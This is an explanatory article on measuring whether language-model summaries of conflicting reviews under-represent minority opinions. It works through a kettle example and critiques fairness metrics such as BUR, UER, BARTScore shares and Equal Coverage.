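# Do large language models smooth over disagreement when they summarise conflicting reviews, and how can it be measured?

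## What does it mean for a summary to smooth over disagreement?

Opinion summarisation is the task of writing one short text that reports what many reviews or comments say about the same thing, such as a film, a kettle, a phone app or a proposed law. Online shops and app stores now show customers these summaries alongside the reviews. They produce them with large language models, which are programs that have learned to write from very large collections of text. Reviewers often disagree, and a summary has room for only part of what they wrote. Smoothing is any change that makes the summary show less disagreement than its sources contain.

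To identify what a summary left out, researchers first break the reviews into separate opinions. An aspect is a feature that reviewers judge, such as a film's plot or a kettle's lid. Polarity is whether an opinion is positive, negative or mixed. Someone who writes that a kettle boils fast but has a flimsy lid has given a positive opinion about speed and a negative one about the lid. The majority opinion is the one that more reviewers in the set hold, and the minority opinion is the one that fewer hold. Both terms apply only to that set, so a majority among eight buyers may well be a minority among all the kettle's owners.

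An extractive program builds a summary by copying sentences from the reviews, while an abstractive one writes new sentences, as language models normally do. Copying makes disagreement harder to report, because each copied sentence gives one person's view, and no single reviewer writes that buyers were divided about the lid. Carenini and Cheung (2008), in *Extractive vs. NLG-based Abstractive Summarization of Evaluative Text*, considered copying two opposed sentences for every disputed feature of a DVD player, but in several cases the result was extremely incoherent. Their abstractive program, which filled in templates, could write that "customers had mixed opinions".

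They then had twenty students read 30 reviews each and rate one summary of either kind. On overall quality, scored from 1 to 5, the abstractive summaries led by 1.4 points where the reviews clashed and by 0.5 where they agreed. The study was small, and only one of the three statistical tests comparing the clashing reviews with the agreeing ones supported the idea that the lead grows with controversy. One student wrote that the abstractive summary understated how negative the reviews were, and that "agreement was reported on some features where none existed". The problem is therefore older than language models, since any program that describes how far reviewers agree can report agreement that isn't there.

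Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, attribute the problem to treating summarising as condensation. Condensing many texts into one coherent text works well when they broadly agree. When they conflict, summarising imposes a coherence that the sources lack, so minority views fade and the summary suggests a consensus that nobody reached. Such conflict isn't rare. In the Rotten Tomatoes review collection that they used, about 40% of the films drew openly opposed judgements on at least one aspect.

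### Eight reviews of a kettle

An invented case helps to keep the different failures apart. Eight people review a kettle. Six are positive and two are negative; one of the two reports a leak, the other a broken lid. Four summaries are on offer:

- Summary A makes four positive statements.
- Summary B makes three positive statements and mentions the leak.
- Summary C makes two positive statements and mentions both the leak and the lid.
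- Summary D says that most buyers liked the kettle and a few reported leaks.

Summary A leaves out the minority opinion. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023) start from this problem in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, noting that a summary of majority opinions alone leaves the minority unrepresented. The omission is hard to catch because every sentence in A may be true, and a line-by-line check against the reviews would then find no errors.

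Omission also comes in degrees, since B and D both drop the lid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, give a real example with four reviews of a chair, two positive and two negative. The summary by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 praised the chair's price and its usefulness to caregivers, and mentioned complaints about the smell and doubts about the quality. It left out that the "red" chair was closer to neon orange, and that one buyer had returned it and lost money on the shipping. Zhang and colleagues count this summary as unfair even though it includes both sides.

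A summary can also fail by hiding that reviewers contradict each other on the same aspect. The kettle reviews described so far don't contradict each other, because one buyer can love the speed while another has a leak. But suppose two of the six satisfied buyers had praised the lid. If Summary C still reports the broken lid and uses its two positive statements for speed and looks, readers will think the lid is simply bad. C can have a good balance of positive and negative statements and still hide the only disagreement between the buyers.

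Kim (2009), in *Generating Comparative Summaries of Contradictory Opinions in Text*, defined this kind of conflict as two sentences about the same aspect with opposite polarity. Kim wanted to show both because contradictory opinions often come from different circumstances rather than bad judgement. For example, a phone owner who hardly touches the buttons may find the battery life good, while one who presses them all day finds it poor. A reader who sees both opinions can work out which owner they resemble. Most systems at the time sorted comments into a positive pile and a negative pile, which left the reader to find the matching pairs.

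Summary D misstates prevalence, the number of reviewers who hold an opinion. Only one person reported a leak, but D says "a few". Its "most" is accurate for six buyers out of eight, but would also fit five or seven. B avoids D's error by giving no quantity, so its reader can't tell whether one kettle leaked or four. *Opinion Mining, Sentiment Analysis, and Opinion Spam Detection* argues for including quantities in opinion summaries for this reason, since half of people calling something bad is different from 5% doing so. A summary can overstate or understate how common a complaint is, but only understating it counts as smoothing. D overstates the leak, so its error isn't smoothing, whereas describing four leaks as "an occasional leak" would be.

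### The first measurements, on tweets

The systematic study of who gets left out of summaries began in 2018 with extractive programs and tweets. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) had eight algorithms summarise three collections of tweets by picking 50 from each. Two collections were grouped by whether a man or a woman had written each tweet, and the third by which side the tweet took in an election. The researchers worried that a group that lost places in the summary would lose much of its audience, because far more people read the chosen tweets than the rest.

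Men wrote 38% of the tweets in the collection about Claritin, an allergy drug, but 30% to 34% of those that five of the eight algorithms selected for their summaries. Neutral tweets made up 7% of the collection about the 2016 US presidential election, but three algorithms gave them one place in 50 or none. To check whether lower quality explained these gaps, Dash and colleagues compared the groups' tweets on measures such as the number of informative words, and found them much alike.

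They conclude that minority groups were under-represented in most cases, but in their third collection, of tweets about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, the majority was often under-represented too. Women wrote 56% of those tweets, and six of the eight algorithms gave them a smaller share of the summary, in one case 40%. Unlike the election figures, the Claritin and #MeToo figures are based on who wrote the tweets, not on the opinions in them. The annotators found that the groups mostly said different things (women tended to support #MeToo, while many of the men wrote about its undesirable side effects), but a woman who criticised the movement would still count towards the women's share.

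### Rival standards of a good summary

Whether any of those shares is too low depends on the standard used. At least four standards are in use, and they lead to different conclusions about the kettle.

Proportional representation requires each opinion's share of the summary to equal its share of the reviews. Three quarters of the kettle's reviewers were positive and so are three quarters of B's statements, so B meets this standard. All of A's statements are positive, which over-represents the majority by 25 percentage points. The argument for this standard is that a summary should be a scaled-down copy of its sources, and that a comment's chance of being included shouldn't depend on who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues use it as their default. Dash and colleagues use a looser version from American employment law, counting a group as harmed only if its selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected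 group's rate.

Equal shares would give each side the same space regardless of its size, which favours C. Dash and colleagues derive the idea from a principle of formal equality, that groups with equal standing in some relevant respect deserve equal treatment. If both groups' tweets are equally good, both groups have the same claim to be read. Equal shares can also help the reader, since a third compliment tells a buyer less than the news about the lid. But with 99 happy buyers and one unhappy one, half of the summary would go to the unhappy buyer. Dash and colleagues note that equal shares may not be achievable when groups differ greatly in size, and they decline to say which standard is better.

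Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object to proportional shares because reviewers repeat each other. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread over four. To match those proportions, a summary has to repeat a positive point, which leaves less room for the complaints. They propose equal coverage instead, meaning that how fully a summary reflects what a reviewer said should not depend, on average, on which side the reviewer was on. One sentence can cover many reviewers, so the summary doesn't need to repeat points.

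In the kettle example, suppose that each positive statement in A, B and C matches what three of the six happy buyers said. A happy buyer will then find, on average, two statements in A that match their own review, one and a half in B, and one in C. On average, an unhappy buyer will find none in A, half a statement in B, and one in C, so only C represents the two groups equally.

But if all six happy buyers had praised the same thing, a single positive statement next to the leak and the lid would satisfy equal coverage. Two thirds of the summary would then be complaints, even though three quarters of buyers liked the kettle. The summary would need a word like "most" to give readers the right idea. Li and colleagues point out that language models can use such words, which they say is another reason not to judge a summary by counting its sentences. Summary D, for example, has one positive and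 one negative claim, so a count would treat it as evenly split, although no reader would.

The least demanding standard is bare mention, which requires only that every side appear somewhere in the summary. Zhang and colleagues allow for it with an adjustable threshold. They would set the threshold high for the opinions of political parties, where strict fairness matters, and think product reviews need less, in the extreme case only a mention of each side. They put that extreme at a threshold of zero, but taken literally, zero would let a summary omit a side entirely, so the threshold has to be slightly higher. Bare mention is easy to satisfy and prevents the worst outcome, in which a buyer never learns that anyone had a problem. It doesn't require a summary to show how common each view is, and it depends heavily on what counts as a side. B passes if the sides are "positive" and "negative",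 but fails if each complaint counts separately, because it leaves out the lid.

| Summary | Proportional shares | Equal shares | Equal coverage (matching statements per happy / unhappy buyer) | Bare mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails, 100% positive | Fails | Fails, 2 / 0 | Fails |
| B | Meets it, 75% positive | Fails | Fails, 1.5 / 0.5 | Passes by side, fails on the lid |
| C | Fails, 50% positive | Meets it | Meets it, 1 / 1 | Passes |
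| D | Fails by count, roughly right by wording | Meets it by count only | Fails, 1 / 0.5 | Passes by side, fails on the lid |

### Isn't a summary supposed to leave things out?

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer A, or something close to it, because a summary exists to condense. Many people who look up a kettle want to know what buyers typically think, and if they wanted every complaint they would read the reviews.

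The companies that publish these summaries build them largely on that view. Amazon describes its review highlights as a short paragraph on the features and sentiments that customers mention frequently. Apple's App Store summaries are 100 to 300 characters long. Its system selects topics first by popularity, then adjusts for balance, among other things, and checks that the selected points are consistent with the app's overall ratings. A complaint from one reviewer in eight would be unlikely to appear in such a summary, though Apple could fairly answer that 300 characters can't cover everything.

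A summary can give the typical verdict and still report a split in very little space. This 95-character summary of kettle reviews gives the verdict, the numbers and both complaints: "Six of eight buyers liked it for its speed and looks; one reported a leak and one a broken lid." In other sets of reviews, the split is itself the verdict. An average of three stars may come from eight lukewarm buyers or from four delighted and four furious ones. In the second case, a summary that calls the kettle "decent" describes an opinion that none of the eight holds.

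The objection is stronger when there are thousands of reviews with hundreds of separate complaints. A summary can still report the overall split in a clause, but it has to leave out most of the rare complaints, and somebody has to choose which ones to include. The four standards don't help much with that choice, because they all depend on how many people said something or which side they were on. A leak in a mains-powered appliance should probably take priority over a dull finish, even if ten times as many buyers mentioned the finish.

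## How can the share of each opinion in a summary be counted?

A reader can easily count that three of Summary B's four statements about the kettle are positive, but a researcher with thousands of summaries needs a program to do the counting. This is harder with language models than it was in the first tweet studies, where the summaries were made of copied tweets and Dash and colleagues only had to look up who wrote each one. A language model composes its own sentences, so the researcher has to decide whose opinion each one reports.

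The full method splits the summary into single statements, assigns each statement to a group of reviewers, and compares each group's share of the summary with its share of the reviews. The last step is arithmetic, so most of the difficulty is in the first two.

### Deciding whose opinion a statement reports

People can count each opinion's share by hand. Zhang and colleagues asked four annotators to break summaries into their smallest separate claims and find which group's posts supported each one. In tweets about the drug Claritin, both men and women had written that it works, so the annotators gave each group half a point for that claim. They kept a separate count of claims that no post supported, which they treated as inventions of the model. In a pilot, the annotators' agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

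Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the summary is split into claims. Suppose Summary C reads "It boils fast and looks good, but one leaked and one had a broken lid." That makes two positive claims and two negative ones. Someone who treats "boils fast and looks good" as a single claim counts one positive and two negative, so the positive share drops from 50% to 33%.

The simplest automatic method skips the splitting and matches words. The program counts each word in the summary towards every group that used it, so a shared word counts for both. Suppose the summary is "The kettle leaks", one happy buyer wrote "The kettle boils fast" and one unhappy buyer wrote "The kettle leaks". The happy buyer's review matches two words and the unhappy buyer's matches three, so a purely negative statement is scored as 40% positive. A group that wrote more text also has more chances to match,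 whatever the summary is about. Longer phrases would be more distinctive, but when Zhang and colleagues tried sequences of two and three words, more than 80% of the summaries had none in common with their sources.

Two other methods compare meaning instead of spelling. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then measures how similar the words in two texts are, so "drips" can match "leaks". BARTScore uses a language model called BART to estimate how probable one text is, given another. Researchers normally use these methods to compare a summary with a reference text, as Aghaebe and colleagues do with critics' verdicts on films. Zhang and colleagues instead combine each group's reviews into a single text and score the summary against both texts.

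They convert these two scores into shares with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises *e* to the power of each result, and divides each of the resulting numbers by their total. Suppose the happy buyers' text scores −3.00 and the unhappy buyers' text −3.11. (BARTScores are average log probabilities, so they are negative.) At a temperature of 0.1, the shares would be 75% and 25%. At a temperature of 1, they would be 53% and 47%.

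The shares therefore depend heavily on the temperature, and the calculation doesn't count statements. If the summary is about equally probable given either group's texts, each group gets a share close to half, even when the summary favours one of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a BARTScore isn't a proportion. They set the temperature to 0.1 because that brought the shares closest to those from human annotation.

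In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) instead used a sentence classifier to test whether summaries of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election leaned left or right. GPT-3.5 first split each summary into simple statements with one opinion each. A smaller language model they had trained on labelled tweets from the same election then labelled each statement as left-leaning or right-leaning. This method comes closest to what the human annotators did, and it produces an actual count of the statements on each side.

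The classifier was right about 92% of the time on tweets held out from its training, but it could be less accurate on summaries because they are worded differently. For example, a language model might write "Many users express concern about the candidates", which would be an unusual tweet. The classifier also has only two labels, so it must assign a neutral sentence to one side or the other.

### Five scores from the same shares

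Once each group has a share of the summary, Zhang and colleagues calculate four scores, and lower is better for all of them. In these scores, *p* is a group's share of the reviews and *q* is its share of the summary.

- Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries that under-represent at least one group. A group counts as under-represented if *q* is less than *τ* × *p*, where *τ* is a tolerance between 0 and 1. They use 0.8, which lets a group lose up to a fifth of its share.
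- Unfair Error Rate (UER) is the average shortfall. For each group, take *p* − *q* if that is positive and zero otherwise, then average over the groups.
- The area-under-curve score (AUC) is the average BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1, for readers who don't want to commit to one. In practice they average over ten evenly spaced values.
- Second-Order Fairness (SOF) describes how unevenly the shortfalls are spread over the groups. It is the average distance between each group's shortfall and the mean shortfall.

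In the kettle example, unhappy buyers wrote 25% of the reviews, so they need at least 20% of the summary. They get none of summary A, so it fails. Their shortfall, measured from their share of the reviews, is 0.25 and the happy buyers' is zero, which gives a UER of 0.125. Summary C also fails, because happy buyers wrote 75% of the reviews and need at least 60% of the summary, but get 50%. Their shortfall is also 0.25, so the UER is again 0.125.

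| Summary | Positive / negative share | Verdict at tolerance 0.8 | UER | AUC | SOF | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% / 0% | Unfair | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | +0.25 |
| B | 75% / 25% | Fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50% / 50% | Unfair | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| D | 50% / 50% by count | Unfair | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

Summary A leaves out the minority and summary C gives it twice its share, yet BUR, UER and SOF are the same for both. This is a serious limitation when measuring whether language models smooth over disagreement, because A does so and C does the opposite. AUC does separate them, since unhappy buyers lose all of their share in A and happy buyers lose only a third of theirs in C. But AUC doesn't show which group lost share either. A summary that gave unhappy buyers 17% instead of 25% would also score 0.33, the same as C.

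The signed difference in the last column fixes this. It is the majority's share of the summary minus its share of the reviews, so it is positive when the summary favours the majority (called majority over-representation in this field) and negative when it favours the minority. With two groups, UER is half the absolute value of the signed difference, so any study that calculated UER already had the numbers needed to calculate the signed difference.

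Huang and colleagues also wanted a signed measure, though for a different purpose. Their second-order statistical parity difference (SPD) takes the gap between the two groups' shares of the sources, subtracts the gap between their shares of the summary, and halves the result. With two groups, this simplifies to the first group's share of the sources minus its share of the summary. If positive reviewers are the first group, A scores −0.25 and C scores +0.25.

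The sign of SPD shows which political side a summary favours, not whether it favours the majority. If a model summarises two sets of tweets, one 75% left-leaning and the other 75% right-leaning, and drops the minority both times, its SPD is −0.25 on the first set and +0.25 on the second. The average is zero, a perfect score, even though the model left out the minority in both summaries. The signed difference is +0.25 both times.

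Averaging the signed difference can also mislead. A model that wrote only left-leaning summaries would score +0.25 on the first set and −0.75 on the second. The average of −0.25 looks like a mild preference for minorities, but the model leans left whatever the input. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each kind of set, not just the overall mean.

#### What the formulas leave out

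D gets the same score as C in the table because the count ignores "most" and "a few", even though D is the only summary that describes how common each view is and C overstates the complaints.

Huang and colleagues made a partial exception in their 2024 study. They gave half the normal weight to any statement containing "the minority", because the human-written summaries they used for training followed a template with that phrase. If D had used "the minority" for the reviewers who reported leaks, its shares would be 67% and 33%, and it would pass. Statements with "a few", "some" or "one in eight" still get the normal weight.

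A tolerance of zero, the setting meant for bare mention, passes even A, because no share can be less than zero.

Zhang and colleagues base *p* on the number of words each group wrote, not the number of reviewers. The table assumes that all eight kettle reviews are equally long. If the two unhappy buyers each wrote twice as much as each of the others, they would account for 40% of the words. They would then need 32% of the summary, and B, which matches the share of buyers exactly, would count as unfair.

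When there are only two groups, SOF has to equal UER. If a summary under-represents one group, it over-represents the other, so one shortfall is always zero, and both shortfalls are equally far from their mean. Yet for GPT-3.5 on the Claritin tweets, Zhang and colleagues report a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17 (both multiplied by 100), and they find a correlation of only 0.43 between the two scores. Their published SOF therefore can't come from the formula as written. They may have averaged the men's and the women's shortfalls over the whole collection before comparing them. That would give a value near zero if both groups were under-represented about equally often, which is how they interpret the score.

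### How well do the automatic shares match human counts?

Zhang and colleagues tested their scores on PerspectiveSumm, a benchmark that they built from six existing collections.

| Collection | Texts | Groups | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | Tweets about an allergy drug | Men, women | 1,350 |
| US Election | Tweets about the 2016 election | Pro-Republican, pro-Democratic, neutral | 1,350 |
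| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | Positive, neutral, negative | 1,500 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | One to five stars | 1,500 |
| Supreme Court | Oral arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 665 |
| Intelligence Squared | Public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 1,421 |

The researchers built the tweet inputs by sampling from each group in chosen proportions. Each Yelp or Amazon input combines eight reviews, and the transcripts are split into segments short enough for the models of the time. The collections already included group labels, except for Yelp, where a program predicted each review's sentiment.

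Only the election, Yelp and Amazon inputs group people by their opinions, and even these groups may not reflect real disagreement. A sample Amazon entry that Zhang and colleagues published does contain a real split, since one three-star reviewer finds some snack bags too small while the others give five stars. But four-star and five-star buyers in another set might say exactly the same things, and the measure would still require the summary to give each group a separate share.

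The main evidence for the BARTScore version is a high correlation, about 0.91, between its shares and the human annotators' shares. This comes from 20 examples of GPT-3.5's summaries of the Claritin tweets. Zhang and colleagues also used this comparison to choose the temperature, so the 0.91 shows how well the method can fit those summaries after tuning. They don't report how well it does on new ones. The groups were men and women, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell praise from complaint.

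The annotators also worked through 20 Yelp examples, where the match looks much worse. By their counts, between 15% and 45% of the summaries were unfair, depending on which of four models wrote them. With the BARTScore version, the range for the same four models was 59% to 62% on the full Yelp collection. The two sets of figures cover different inputs, and 20 examples is a small number, but the human counts differ clearly between models while the BARTScore figures hardly differ.

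In a second test, Zhang and colleagues replaced 100 Claritin summaries with tweets copied from the source. Some of these fake summaries contained five tweets, all by men, and others kept the true ratio of men to women. The men-only summaries scored clearly worse on all three versions of the measure. The difference was smallest with word matching, because women had used many of the same words. The test shows that the scores respond to an extreme imbalance when the text is copied. A language model's summary is harder to score because it rewords what people wrote.

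The three versions also give different results. For the same GPT-4 summaries of the Yelp reviews, word matching gives a BUR of 20%, BERTScore 37% and BARTScore 61%. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the three, as does *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025), which tests models that have had some of their parameters removed. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) uses only BARTScore, on the grounds that it agrees better with human judgement. BURs from two studies therefore can't be compared unless both used the same version.

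Both 2025 papers also describe BUR as the share of summaries that are fair, yet they treat lower values as better, which makes sense only under the original definition. This way of measuring is still in use. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) applies five fairness metrics to 13 models' summaries of political news.

### What if the answer is always half and half?

The REFER study makes it possible to check the BARTScore version against simple arithmetic. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model summarised 900 sets of election tweets and 900 of product reviews. A third of the sets were split evenly and the rest 75/25, with each side in the majority equally often.

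A useless measure that always returned 50% for each side would find nothing wrong with the 300 balanced sets. In the other 600, a summary must give the majority 60% to count as fair, so the measure would rate every summary unfair, with a UER and an SOF of 12.5 when multiplied by 100. Over all 900 sets, the BUR would be 66.67, and the UER and SOF would both be 8.33. Huang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but these scores can be set beside their results for the ordinary prompt, which simply asks for a summary.

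| Score | Always half and half | Reported for tweets | Reported for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUR | 66.67 | 66.44 to 66.67 | 54.67 to 58.22 |
| UER | 8.33 | 8.57 to 8.78 | 7.84 to 8.09 |
| SOF | 8.33 | 8.36 to 8.56 | 6.22 to 6.66 |

The tweet results are almost what a useless measure that always reported an even split would produce. For three of the five models, BUR is exactly 66.67, or 600 summaries out of 900, and 600 is also the number of skewed sets. SOF is about 0.01 on balanced tweet sets and 0.12 to 0.13 on skewed ones, where a constant even split would give 0 and 0.125. The small differences could come from slight scatter around 50% and from the fact that 30 tweets can't be divided exactly 75/25.

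The review results are further away, so the measure isn't returning a constant there. They are also harder to interpret, because the review SOF averages about 9 across the three types of set in the study's breakdown but is about 6.5 for the same prompt in its main table.

The tweet numbers are very unlikely to mean the reverse, that the models erased the minority in every skewed set, as Summary A does, although this is possible in principle because the scores have no sign. A 25% minority can lose at most 0.25, so an average that high would require nearly every summary to lose the minority completely. The softmax gives one side more than 99% only when the two scores differ by about 0.46 or more, and on the balanced sets the difference must have been close to zero.

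That leaves two explanations for the near-even shares. The measure may be insensitive, because both camps tweeted about the same election and any summary of it may be about equally probable given either camp's tweets. Or the measure may be right and the summaries really are even-handed. A model that always writes one sentence about Clinton's supporters and one about Trump's would produce these numbers.

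One of the study's experiments could help to decide between them. Huang and colleagues also tried an "oracle" prompt, which gives the model the true number of tweets on each side and asks for a summary that reflects it. If the measure always returned an even split, this prompt couldn't improve the score. They report that it was the fairest prompt on both SOF and SPD, so the measure does respond to some differences between summaries. It is hard to say how strongly, because they show the oracle results only in a bar chart, without figures. Prompts that asked the model to count the opinions itself changed SOF on the skewed tweet sets by at most 6.6%.

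Even exact figures might not settle it, because a model that has the true numbers may state them outright. In one example from the study, the larger Llama model began its summary with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative". Readers would find that very useful, but it can't improve the scores, just as "most" doesn't in Summary D.

Huang and colleagues also used a classifier to calculate SPD for the same summaries, which provides a second check. On balanced tweet sets, the gaps were 0.33 to 0.39, far from an even split. This may not mean the summaries were uneven, because working out the sign of SPD, which the study doesn't report, makes the classifier look unreliable too.

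On the sets that were 75% Republican, the gap was 0.55 to 0.62. It must favour the Democratic side, because the Republican share could rise by only 25 points. The classifier must therefore have labelled roughly 80% to 87% of the statements as Democratic. If the gaps on the other sets also favour the Democratic side, it labelled 83% to 89% as Democratic when the tweets were balanced, and 85% to 90% when they were 75% Democratic. On these figures, the classifier's estimate rises by only about four points between the mostly Republican and mostly Democratic sets, while the true Democratic share rises by 50. Either these models wrote mostly Democratic-leaning summaries whatever mix of tweets they were given, or the classifier labels most summary prose as Democratic.

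For the reviews, the same calculation gives a positive share of about 72% when a quarter of the reviewers were positive, and about 89% when three quarters were. The classifier's output does change with the input here, but by 17 percentage points, whereas a proportional change would be 50.

The two methods contradict each other on the tweets, and each gives nearly the same answer whatever the mix of tweets. A better test would use reworded summaries whose composition is known in advance, some like A, some like B and some like C, and check whether the measured shares track that composition.

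Under both explanations of the BARTScore results, the majority is the under-represented group in the skewed tweet sets. A summary that splits its space evenly between two groups fails the 0.8 tolerance whenever the majority makes up more than 62.5% of the tweets, so a high BUR can come entirely from summaries that give the minority too much space. The study's finding that two thirds of the tweet summaries are unfair is therefore not evidence that language models drop minority opinions.

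## How can one measure whether every group of reviewers is covered?

Even a perfect method of counting shares would face the objection from Li and colleagues that reviewers repeat each other. If the kettle's happy buyers praised only its speed and its looks, a summary with one complaint would need three compliments to be 75% positive, so it would have to repeat one.

Real reviews overlap a good deal. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, Malon (2023) had crowdworkers judge whether each of an Amazon product's eight reviews supported each sentence of a human-written summary. They found support in 627 of 1,920 review-sentence pairs, so on average about 2.6 of the eight reviews supported a given sentence.

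Li and colleagues propose two measures based on equal coverage, their alternative to proportional shares. Equal Coverage scores a single summary, and Coverage Parity scores a system over a whole collection. Lower scores are better on both.

### Equal Coverage, step by step

1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into statements of one fact each and removes phrases such as "reviewers say". When two statements mean nearly the same thing, the program keeps only one, so repeating a compliment gains nothing.
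2. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, gives the probability that each review supports each statement. The program cuts long reviews into chunks of up to 100 words and uses the chunk with the highest probability.
3. A review's coverage is the average of its probabilities over all the statements. A group's coverage is the average over its reviews, and overall coverage is the average over all reviews.
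4. Equal Coverage is the average distance between the groups' coverage and the overall coverage. Zero means that every group is equally covered.

With two groups, the result is always half the gap between them, whatever their sizes.

In the kettle example, suppose the entailment model makes no mistakes and, as before, three of the six happy buyers support each positive statement and one of the two unhappy buyers supports each complaint. In Summary B, a happy buyer supports 1.5 of the four statements on average, so the happy group's coverage is 0.375. An unhappy buyer supports 0.5 statements on average, so the unhappy group's coverage is 0.125. Overall coverage is (6 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.125) / 8, or 0.3125. The happy group's coverage differs from this by 0.0625 and the unhappy group's by 0.1875, so the average difference is 0.125.

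| Summary | Happy buyers | Unhappy buyers | All eight | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One buyer reports the leak, the other the lid* | | | | |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Both unhappy buyers report both faults* | | | | |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |

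In the original case, C gets a perfect score, while B ranks first under proportional shares. But if each unhappy buyer had both a leak and a broken lid, B would score better than C, even though the summaries and the number of unhappy buyers are the same.

The reversal comes from how many statements it takes to mention each member of a group once. Each compliment covers three of the six happy buyers, so two compliments are enough. When the two unhappy buyers have different complaints, mentioning both takes two statements, so equal coverage calls for two compliments and two complaints, which is C. When both buyers report both faults, one complaint covers them both. The ideal is then two compliments to one complaint, or 67% positive, and B at 75% is closer to that than C at 50%.

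Equal coverage and proportional shares differ only when buyers on one side repeat each other more than buyers on the other. If no two buyers had said the same thing, a summary would need six compliments and two complaints to cover everyone, and equal coverage would require exactly proportional shares. Equal coverage also differs from equal shares, which would favour C in both halves of the table.

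The measure gives complaints less room when reviewers corroborate them, and in the second half of the table it favours the summary that leaves out the broken lid. This is odd if the concern is smoothing, because two buyers who independently report the same leak and the same broken lid are better evidence of a bad kettle than two buyers with one complaint each.

Malon's own measure has a different bias. It removes repeated and trivial statements from a summary, then calculates the average share of reviews that support each remaining statement. Without those corrections, its scores are those in the "All eight" column, where A comes first because compliments have more supporters. Malon acknowledges that such a measure may overlook rare but serious reports, such as a product catching fire. So measuring support doesn't protect a minority unless the measure also compares the groups.

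### What a perfect score can miss

Equal Coverage compares averages, so it can be zero even when the summary includes nothing that some reviewers said. In C, each of the two compliments might come from a different three of the six happy buyers, or both might come from the same three. In the second case, the summary leaves out everything the other three said, but the score is still zero.

Researchers who study voting take a different approach. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), on choosing statements to represent a population, holds that each person is entitled to one statement that represents them well, rather than to average agreement with the whole list. In line with this, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, count the people who approve of none of the selected opinions. In the kettle example, A leaves both unhappy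 buyers without a statement, and B leaves one of them without one.

They also use a rule called justified representation. If *k* statements are to represent *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who share an opinion must include someone who approves of a selected statement. With eight buyers and four statements, a group needs at least two people. Two unhappy buyers with different complaints don't qualify, so A satisfies the rule. If both had reported a leak, they would qualify and A would fail. The rule therefore protects a minority more when its members corroborate each other, the reverse of Equal Coverage. It is harder to apply to reviews because buyers don't vote on each other's complaints. Hafid and colleagues have votes from their participants, but for reviews an entailment model would have to estimate how buyers would vote.

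Equal Coverage also doesn't measure whether a summary reports the right number of people. Li and colleagues published a sample task about a satellite radio in which two of the four negative reviews attack the company's customer service, but the summary smooths this over by saying that "one experienced poor customer service". An entailment model may well classify both reviews as supporting that statement, and the summary would then get full credit for covering them.

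A summary may get no credit for reporting disagreement directly. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows a summary of handbag reviews that includes "Opinions on size vary". No single review is likely to support that statement, because each buyer has only one opinion about the size. C could also score zero while hiding a disagreement about the kettle's lid, as long as its other statements covered the happy buyers well enough.

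Finally, a summary can score well even if it covers every group poorly. If no review supports any of its statements, both groups have zero coverage and the summary is perfectly fair by this measure. A milder form of this problem probably helps explain why, in Li and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, randomly picked sentences scored 0.062, while all thirteen language models scored between 0.068 and 0.088 (lower is better). A sentence copied from one review often has little support from the others, so coverage tends to be low for both groups and the gap between them small. Malon's figures fit this explanation, since randomly chosen sentences had less support than human-written summaries. Equal Coverage should therefore always be reported with overall coverage, so that readers can see whether a summary with a good score covers both groups well or barely covers either.

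### Coverage Parity: which way does a system lean?

Equal Coverage doesn't show which group a summary favours. In the table, B in the first half and C in the second both score 0.125, although B favours the happy buyers and C the unhappy ones. A system that always leans towards praise can therefore get the same average score as one that leans towards praise and criticism equally often, although only the first would consistently mislead shoppers.

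For every review in the collection, Coverage Parity subtracts the product's overall coverage from the review's coverage. It averages these differences, with their signs, over all positive reviews and separately over all negative ones. It then takes the absolute value of each group's average and averages the results.

Suppose one system writes summaries like B for two kettles, each with unhappy buyers who have different complaints. The differences average +0.0625 for positive reviews and −0.1875 for negative ones, so Coverage Parity is 0.125. Another system writes a summary like B for one such kettle and a summary like C for a kettle where two unhappy buyers each report both faults. Its differences cancel, so Coverage Parity is zero. Average Equal Coverage is 0.125 for both systems.

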